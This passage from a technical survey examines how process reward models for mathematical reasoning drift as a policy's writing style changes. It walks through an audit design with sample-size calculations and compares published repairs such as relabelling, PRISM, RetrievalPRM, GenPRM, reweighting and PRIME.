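Finding out whether a change in style has made the scores less accurate requires comparing them with correctness. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The following audit applies that idea to style, using problems with known answers that the policy hasn't trained on.

To detect drift, the developer first collects a fresh labelled sample. The starting policy and the current one each solve every problem eight times, and a script checks the answers. People should read a subset, because bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. For each policy, the developer records how often a correct solution outscores a wrong one to the same problem, and the average score of the wrong solutions. If that average rises from 0.45 to 0.60 during training, the PRM has become worse at detecting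 wrong solutions. The cause could be subtler mistakes by a stronger policy rather than a change in style.

The second part keeps the mistakes the same and varies the style. For each problem, the developer takes one correct and one wrong solution and has a language model rewrite each in both the old style and the new one. All four texts should be rewrites so that they all carry traces of the rewriting model, and people should check a sample for changes in the mathematics. The PRM then scores all four. The accuracies below are invented.

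| Correct solution | Wrong solution | Correct one scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Old style | Old style | 85% |
| New style | New style | 80% |
| New style | Old style | 94% |
| Old style | New style | 63% |

The first two rows compare solutions within one style. A fall from 85% to 80% means the PRM has become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the new style. The last two rows compare solutions across styles, and the gap between 94% and 63% comes from a bonus for the new style. With the formulas used for RM-Bench, the bonus is 0.61 standard deviations, compared with a correctness gap of about 0.9. In this example the bonus is the more urgent problem, because a group of solutions sampled during training will often contain both styles.

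Small audits can't see a drop from 85% to 80%. If the old-style and new-style pairs came from different problems, a test with the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop) would need about 900 pairs in each style. Using the same solutions in both styles reduces the number, since only problems where the two verdicts differ carry information. If $\psi$ is the share of such problems and $\delta$ is the drop, the number of problems needed is roughly

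$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\psi}{\delta^2}$$

where 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, from the two test settings.

| Verdicts that differ between styles | Problems needed for a 5-point drop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 25% | 790 |

A pilot with 100 problems would estimate $\psi$, the share of verdicts that differ. If $\psi$ is 15%, a test on those 100 problems could reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more. The drop can't be larger than $\psi$, so it would be at most 15 points. The 30 questions of one AIME year would be too few to detect even a drop that large reliably.

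Several pairs from the same problem provide less information than the same number from different problems, because a PRM that misjudges one solution to a problem tends to misjudge others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight solutions to the same problem. If the same correlation held here, eight pairs per problem would provide as much information as $8/(1+7\times0.53)=1.7$ independent pairs. The audit would then need about 280 problems instead of 470, but more than 2,200 pairs.

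The audit also needs problems that the policy sometimes solves. At a success rate of 60%, eight attempts almost always include both a correct and a wrong solution. At 2%, they do so only 15% of the time, so finding 470 usable problems would require more than 3,000 candidates. Repeated audits also need a stricter threshold. With ten audits during a run, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lowering the risk to 0.5% per audit reduces that chance to about 5% but raises the number of usable problems needed from 470 to about 800.

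Matched pairs can't detect every kind of drift. If the model collapses into one-sentence non-answers, there is no mathematics to rewrite in the old style, so only the fresh sample would reveal the collapse. The audit also needs answer keys, and learned rewards are most useful where there are none. A developer who trains on proofs or open-ended problems can audit the PRM on problems with known answers, but has to assume that it makes similar errors on the rest.

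## Repairs: new labels, new training data and different scorers

Researchers have tried to repair reward models by changing their labels, training traces, input text, loss function and the kind of judgment they produce. Most of these repairs did well in their developers' own tests, but few of those tests included a reasoning style missing from the repaired model's training data.

### Labels that credit a correction

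Under the first-error convention, a correction gets no credit. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the convention with two rules for the steps after a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is wrong, and a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is right. The table applies the old and new rules to the thinking trace for the algebra problem.

| Paragraph | Labels stop at first error | Everything after the error is wrong | New rules |
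|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the denominator | Right | Right | Right |
| Expands to 6x − 7 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Concludes that x = 7 | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Finds that 7/14 is not 2/5 | None | Wrong | Probably right |
| Corrects to 6x − 14 and gets 14 | None | Wrong | Right |
| Checks 14/35 | None | Wrong | Right |

The fourth paragraph is a borderline case because it exposes the mistake without correcting it. Two paragraphs still count as wrong under the new rules, so even a PRM that learned those rules perfectly would reject this trace if the trace is scored by its lowest-scoring step. The new labels help only with a scoring rule such as using the last step's score, as Yang's team did.

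The team first measured how often existing PRMs accepted solutions with correct answers, comparing error-free solutions with ones in which the writer made a mistake and later corrected it. The Qwen PRM's acceptance rate fell from 98% on the error-free solutions to 88% on the self-correcting ones, Skywork's from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd's from 79% to 27%.

The first-error convention doesn't explain this pattern well. Math-Shepherd lost the most, even though it learned from rollout labels, which can give credit when a solution recovers from an error. Lenient scorers also do well on this test, because every solution in it reaches the correct answer. In a separate test on single steps, the Qwen PRM did about as well as a scorer that approved every step would have. It approved 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it approved were correct.

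To build a better PRM, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write thinking traces divided into meaningful steps. OpenAI's o1 then labelled the steps under the new rules. People who checked the labels accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's, so the method needs a strong judge. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM chose a correct solution from 64 candidates for 81.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing PRM. On the 30 AIME problems, the new PRM tied with Math-Shepherd at eight correct.

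An ablation suggests that the new rules helped mainly by supplying more labels. When the team trained on the same solutions but dropped every step after the first error, best-of-64 accuracy on MATH fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. When they added more solutions to make up for the lost labels, accuracy returned to 79.2%. On AIME the new rules stayed ahead, but by only one or two problems. The team did not compare the new rules with the harsher convention of marking all later steps wrong, where the new rules should make the most difference.

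Yang's team also provides evidence on writer shift. They trained a second PRM on the same solutions with rollout labels, using the Qwen writer as the completer. They then fine-tuned a Llama model on the same example traces as the Qwen writer, so the two probably wrote in a similar style. In best-of-64 selection on MATH, the PRM trained on o1 labels beat the one trained on rollout labels by 2.6 points on Qwen's solutions and by 8.2 on Llama's. The larger gain on Llama's solutions would make sense if rollout labels depend on the completer as well as the step. But Llama also had more room to improve. As a share of the failures left by the rollout-trained PRM, the gains were closer, at 11% for Qwen and 15% for Llama.

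The closest test on an unfamiliar style used thinking traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, split either at blank lines or at words such as "wait". Each AIME problem had ten candidates, at most two of them correct. Depending on the split, the new PRM picked a correct candidate for 15 or 16 of the 30 problems, and the best alternative did so for 10 or 11. The new PRM was therefore still better when the source and layout of the traces changed. Both sources produce thinking traces, however, and nobody has tested this PRM on terse human solutions.

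In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept rollout labels but changed which completions count as successes. A language model checks each completion that reaches the right answer, and if the completion got there by correcting the step under test, it no longer counts in that step's favour. The paragraph with 6x − 7 would then lose the credit it gets from completions that correct the error. The change raised a 7-billion-parameter PRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

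The team then retrained the PRM several times, replacing a training step's label with the PRM's score whenever the two differed by more than a threshold. F1 rose to 57.4. However, this procedure could entrench a style bias. If the PRM gives 0.2 to a correct terse step labelled 1, the next round of training uses 0.2 as the label. The tests wouldn't reveal this, because the best-of-8 candidates came from the same Qwen2.5 family that wrote the training solutions. The final PRM averaged 75.9% on those candidates, compared with 75.8% for majority voting.

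### Training on thinking traces

ReasonFlux-PRM, which Zou and colleagues built after finding that existing PRMs struggled with thinking traces, learned from 10,000 thinking traces paired with their final responses. The label for each step of a thinking trace combines three scores:

- Alignment is the similarity between the step and the corresponding step of the final response. A text encoder turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them.
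- Quality is GPT-4o's judgement of whether the step is sound, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response.
- Coherence is high if the step resembles the one before it more than it resembles steps from unrelated traces.

If the three scores are $r^1$, $r^2$ and $r^3$, the combined label is

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{e^{r^k}}{e^{r^1}+e^{r^2}+e^{r^3}}\,r^k$$

so the highest of the three gets the most weight.

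A fourth score applies to the whole trace. GPT-4o extracts an outline of the strategy, another model tries the problem several times using that outline, and the score is the share of correct answers. This avoids judging the wording of the trace, but it brings back a form of writer shift, since a strategy that suits one model may be too hard for another.

The alignment score could penalise useful exploration. Suppose a sound step gets 0.9 for quality and 0.8 for coherence. Its label is 0.84 if it closely matches the final response (an alignment of 0.8), but 0.72 if it explores a method that the response leaves out (an alignment of 0.2). The weighting reduces this penalty to 0.12, from the 0.20 that a plain average would give. Zou's team added the quality score partly to protect sound exploratory steps.

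Alignment is also poor at catching mistakes. The lines 5x = 6x − 7 and 5x = 6x − 14 are nearly identical as text, so an encoder would probably give the wrong one a high alignment with a response that contains the right one. Trying numerators one at a time until the fraction equals 2/5 would find the answer, but it looks much less like the response. The paper's ablation study varies the weights of the trace score and the PRM reward but never removes the alignment score, so we don't know how much the alignment score hurts exploration.

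ReasonFlux-PRM's reported average gains are 12.1% in fine-tuning, 4.5% in reinforcement learning and 6.3% in test-time selection. The fine-tuning figure is close to the gain over data chosen by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which works out at 11.6 points. The gain over the human-curated s1K set is 4.7 points. In the count used earlier, the model fine-tuned on ReasonFlux-PRM's 1,000 traces answered 540 of the 758 questions correctly, compared with 496 for the human-curated set and 489 for the best of the earlier selections.

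For reinforcement learning, the team mixed the PRM's score with a check of the final answer. The table shows averages over the four tests.

| Policy | Answer check only | With Qwen PRM | With ReasonFlux-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (thinking) | 56.3% | 58.5% | 61.3% |

The Qwen PRM helped the thinking model too, by 2.2 points, although using it to guide generation usually made thinking models slightly worse. ReasonFlux-PRM added about 3 points more for both policies.

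The test-time gain is the hardest to interpret. The candidates came from a model fine-tuned on data that ReasonFlux-PRM had selected, so the model had learned to write the kind of trace this PRM scores highly. The data-selection test is better evidence of transfer. It used traces from Gemini, while the PRM's training data came mainly from public collections such as OpenThoughts, which contains traces from DeepSeek-R1. As with Yang's PRM, however, the traces came from a new model but had a familiar thinking style.

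Zou and colleagues also show that ReasonFlux-PRM separates R1's traces from Gemini's much more clearly than the Qwen PRM did. They treat this as a sign that ReasonFlux-PRM can judge quality, but a PRM trained on R1's traces might separate the two just by recognising R1's style.

### Showing the reward model similar examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* proposes RetrievalPRM, which gives a PRM solved examples. An encoder first finds the questions most similar to the current one, and their solutions go into the prompt with each step marked right or wrong. The method then searches the solutions to those questions for steps that resemble the step to be scored. It searches only related questions because similar steps can mean different things in different problems. For example, the letter p might stand for a prime number in one problem and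 a probability in another.

RetrievalPRM's average F1 on ProcessBench was 65.8, compared with 56.5 for a Qwen PRM trained on the same human labels.

| Retrieved examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9 |
| Steps | 63.0 |
| Questions | 65.0 |
| Questions and steps | 65.8 |

About 3 of the 9 points came from training differences unrelated to retrieval. The retrieved steps, which were meant to handle unfamiliar ways of reasoning, added only 0.8 points when similar questions were already included. Nearly all of that gain came from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, where the steps added 2.9 points.

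RetrievalPRM's higher F1 also came with more false positives. On Omni-MATH, it located the error in 53% of the flawed solutions, up from 30% for the Qwen PRM, but wrongly flagged an error in 37% of the correct ones, up from 14%. That makes it a riskier filter for correct solutions written in a style unfamiliar to the PRM.

All the retrieved examples come from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, which contain short model-written solutions, so none would closely match the style of a thinking trace or a terse proof. Adding graded human proofs and thinking traces to the collection would be easy, and would test whether examples in the right style help without retraining.

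*ContextPRM* (2025) describes a PRM that takes only the question, the previous step and the current step as input, and judges whether the current step follows. Earlier steps can't affect the score, which might help with long traces. But in the algebra trace, the paragraph that begins "Wait, the 2 has to multiply the 7 as well" refers to an equation three paragraphs earlier, so this PRM would have to judge the correction without the mistake in its input.

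The tests of this PRM varied the subject but not the style, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the test solutions. In nine fields far from mathematics, such as law and history, weighting votes by the PRM's scores raised accuracy by 6.5% over plain majority voting, while an earlier PRM trained on the same solutions raised it by 2.2%. In mathematics, the new PRM did 2.2% worse than the earlier one.

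### Contrasting right steps with plausible wrong ones

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on wrong steps that score too high. On PRMBench, the Qwen PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The paper attributes this partly to an imbalance in the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, so training favors approving a step when the evidence is unclear.

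PRISM applies the pairwise loss to single steps, so the PRM learns to score a correct next step above a wrong one. Both steps follow the same partial solution, so any bonus for the style of the earlier text cancels out, but a bonus for the style of the step itself remains.

PRM800K yields about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues use a later step from the same solution as the wrong continuation, because it comes too early even if it is true. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training then moves from easy pairs to hard ones and leaves out any pair that the original PRM ranks in the wrong order.

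| Version | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Comparisons, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary loss with added wrong steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The added wrong steps did little with the ordinary loss, so the improvement depends on using them in comparisons.

PRISM could make a PRM worse at scoring terse solutions. In the numbered solution to the algebra problem, step 2 states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and step 5 that the numerator is 14. PRISM could use step 5 as a wrong continuation of step 2, but a person in a hurry might well write step 5 straight after step 2, and a competent reader would accept it. The method therefore teaches the PRM to penalise skipped steps, on top of any preference for small steps already in PRM800K's labels. Leaving out the pairs that the PRM ranks wrongly also removes the examples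 most likely to correct an existing style bonus.

The paper's theory makes light of rejected correct steps. It proves that if a verifier never accepts a wrong solution, rejecting some correct ones only means that best-of-N needs more samples. When a verifier makes both kinds of error, both lower the limit. Suppose it accepts a share $f$ of wrong solutions and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones, a proportion $p$ of the candidates is correct, and best-of-N picks at random among the accepted ones. With many samples, accuracy approaches

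$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

If half the candidates were correct and the step-level rates above held for whole solutions, the limit would be 58% for the Qwen PRM and 65% for PRISM. But if PRISM rejected more than 35% of the correct solutions written in an unfamiliar style, and the other rates stayed the same, its limit would fall below the Qwen PRM's.

The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the length of the trace. If errors are independent across steps, a filter that rejects any solution with a flagged step would reject 74% of correct ten-step solutions using PRISM, compared with 35% using the Qwen PRM.

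PRISM beat the Qwen PRM by up to 22% in guided generation and up to 33% in best-of-N. The gains were especially large on solutions to 100 MATH problems by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Agrawal and colleagues included as an unfamiliar writer. This tests transfer to a new writer, but Llama's ordinary step-by-step solutions are not far from the training style. In reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K when trained with PRISM's scores and 31.2% with the Qwen PRM's. PRISM was slightly behind on OlympiadBench. The comparison doesn't include the policy's accuracy before training, so it can't show whether either PRM improved it.

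### Reweighting the training data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove a style bonus from an ordinary preference reward model, not a PRM. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on 74,508 pairs of replies and examined how each pair contributed to the model's bias.

To find out, they sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model. If the versions that fit a certain pair well also do well on the hard split of RM-Bench, giving that pair more weight should improve performance there. In symbols, the susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to pair $j$ is

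$$\chi_j=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi,\ \ell_j-L\right)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$ and $L$ is the average loss over all pairs. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The team chose a target, higher loss on the easy split and lower loss on the hard split, and solved for the smallest change of weights that should produce it. Then they retrained the model with the new weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the better and worse replies.

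Across all subjects, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard split and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy split. A second target, which treated each subject separately, improved the mathematics results more. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the mathematics results with the formulas used earlier for RM-Bench.

| Reward model, mathematics | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness gap | Style bonus |
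|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| First target | 77.3% | 58.4% | 35.2% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Second target | 71.5% | 58.8% | 44.1% | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Reweighting cut the style bonus by almost two thirds in the best case. It didn't make the model better at mathematics, and the correctness gap shrank slightly. The style bonus and the model's weakness at mathematics are separate failures, and reweighting addresses only the bonus.

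The first target lowered accuracy by 44 points on the easy split of the safety questions that a model should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful reply was preferred to a short refusal. Reweighting had given these pairs less weight because the better reply was longer. When the team restored the pairs' normal weight, the drop shrank to 13 points and the gain on the hard split remained. Few other repairs allow a side effect to be traced to particular examples.

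The target and the test both came from RM-Bench, so the result may not hold for styles that the benchmark leaves out. On RewardBench 2, a partly independent check, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first target and 4.3 with the second. The weights transferred to Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, where accuracy on the hard split rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points with the first target. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was only 2.8 points.

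To apply the method to thinking traces, someone would first need a benchmark with correct and wrong solutions in both the old style and the new, such as the matched pairs from the audit.

### Scorers that write out a check

A conventional PRM has to judge a step in one pass, so it may rely on how the step looks. A generative verifier can redo the calculation. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes an analysis of each step and then a short program to check it. For the line with 6x − 7, the program could expand 2(3x − 7) and would get 6x − 14 whether the line came from a neat list or a rambling trace.

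The training set has only 23,000 examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the first labels came from rollouts. A step counts as right if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. This label depends less on the completer's strength than a raw success rate does. If a strong completer succeeds 75% of the time both before and after a routine step, and a weak one succeeds 40% of the time, the ratio is 1 for both. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then wrote the analyses and programs. Zhao's team discarded about half of the solutions because the rollout labels disagreed with a judging model.

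With 7 billion parameters, GenPRM had an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, and 80.5 when it averaged eight checks of each step. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM got 78.3. A model trained on the same data as GenPRM to answer "Yes" or "No" without a written check got 60.0. Most of the benefit came from the analysis in words, since a version of GenPRM trained without programs still reached 78.8 with eight checks.

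Written checks look less impressive on PRMBench. Agrawal's team also tested GenPRM and ThinkPRM, a 2025 generative verifier that reasons at length before giving its verdicts.

| Reward model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| GenPRM | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| ThinkPRM | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 52.9% | 70.1% |

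GenPRM rejected almost half of the correct steps. It had led the smaller PRMs on ProcessBench, but that advantage didn't carry over to this test, which has different solutions and kinds of error. ThinkPRM was more balanced between accepting correct steps and catching errors, but PRISM, which doesn't write out checks, did better at both.

Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM on solutions by Gemma 3 and Qwen, and it selected well among both. Gemma's solutions came from a new source, but they were also ordinary in style. GenPRM's training solutions were unusually uniform because the team made each one begin with "Step 1:". It is not yet known how GenPRM handles thinking traces or terse proofs. A program is also little help when a proof step is an argument rather than a calculation. The best evidence that a written check helps outside the scorer's training subject is still the comparison across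 14 fields, where a single verdict on the whole solution worked better than step-by-step verdicts.

### Updating the reward model as the writer changes

All the repairs so far produce a fixed reward model, but as a policy trains, its solutions can become different from the ones that model was trained on. PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest solutions. It uses an implicit PRM, as proposed by Yuan and colleagues, which only needs labels for whether each final answer is right. In each round the policy writes solutions, a script checks the answers, the PRM trains on the results, and its step scores then help train the policy.

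Updating the PRM during training addresses the change of writer directly, because the labels always describe the current writer. It should also weaken a style bonus that has stopped being useful. In the earlier example, where the verbose solution was better in 73% of pairs, the best-fitting bonus was about 1.0. Once the policy has learned to pad its wrong solutions too, that share might fall to 50%, which would make the best-fitting bonus zero. A frozen PRM would keep adding the old bonus. In the PRIME team's own comparison, a frozen PRM became less accurate on the policy's solutions as training went on, while the updated one became more accurate.

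Updating a PRM doesn't make it a generally better judge. Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores of only about 31 on ProcessBench for two implicit PRMs from the same team, both fixed after training. An updated PRM is useful because its data are fresh, so it would need retraining for the next writer. It also needs answer keys, so it can't help with proofs. And if a group of solutions contains no correct ones, the PRM can't learn from the new labels which wrong solution is closer to being correct.

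### Costs, and which failure each repair addresses

| Repair | Main failure it addresses | Closest test on an unfamiliar style | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that credit a correction | First-error convention | Another model's thinking traces, split differently | A strong judge for every training step |
| ReasonFlux-PRM | Weak judgement of thinking traces | Gemini's thinking traces | GPT-4o's judgements and trial solutions for each training trace |
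| RetrievalPRM | Question shift | None | Long prompts, and a separate pass for each step |
| PRISM | Wrong steps that score too high | Ordinary solutions by Llama | Retraining on existing labels |
| Reweighting | Style bonus | None | About 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, plus retraining |
| GenPRM | Weak judgement of the mathematics | Ordinary solutions by Gemma | A written check of every step, each time |
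| Updating, as in PRIME | Writer shift and drift | The current policy's own traces | Continuous retraining, and answer keys |

None of these repairs targets errors that accumulate as the reasoning gets longer. Better accuracy on each step and averaging several checks both help, but PRISM and RetrievalPRM reject more correct work than the PRMs they improve on. Recalibration, which corrects the level of the scores, is a separate repair that could follow any of these.

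Judge labels can take little compute compared with rollouts, which take a lot on long traces. Yang's team spent about 23,040 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to label roughly a million steps with eight completions each. Labels from two completers, one Qwen and one Llama, matched on only 79% of the steps in a sample, and less often on longer solutions. Reweighting is also a one-off step, and developers can reuse the weights for other models in the same family. *SteerRM*, which suppresses formatting features while the reward model scores, needs no retraining. Wang and colleagues report that its best gains on the hard split of RM-Bench were 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 when it took its examples from RM-Bench itself.

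A written check takes extra compute every time someone uses the reward model. On a set of AMC competition problems, Zhao and colleagues compared using tokens for GenPRM with using them to generate more solutions and take a majority vote. The vote was more accurate with a small token budget, and GenPRM was more accurate only with a large one. The vote also depends only on the final answers, not on how the solutions are written, so where answers are short and easy to compare, it is a low-compute baseline for any of these repairs to beat.
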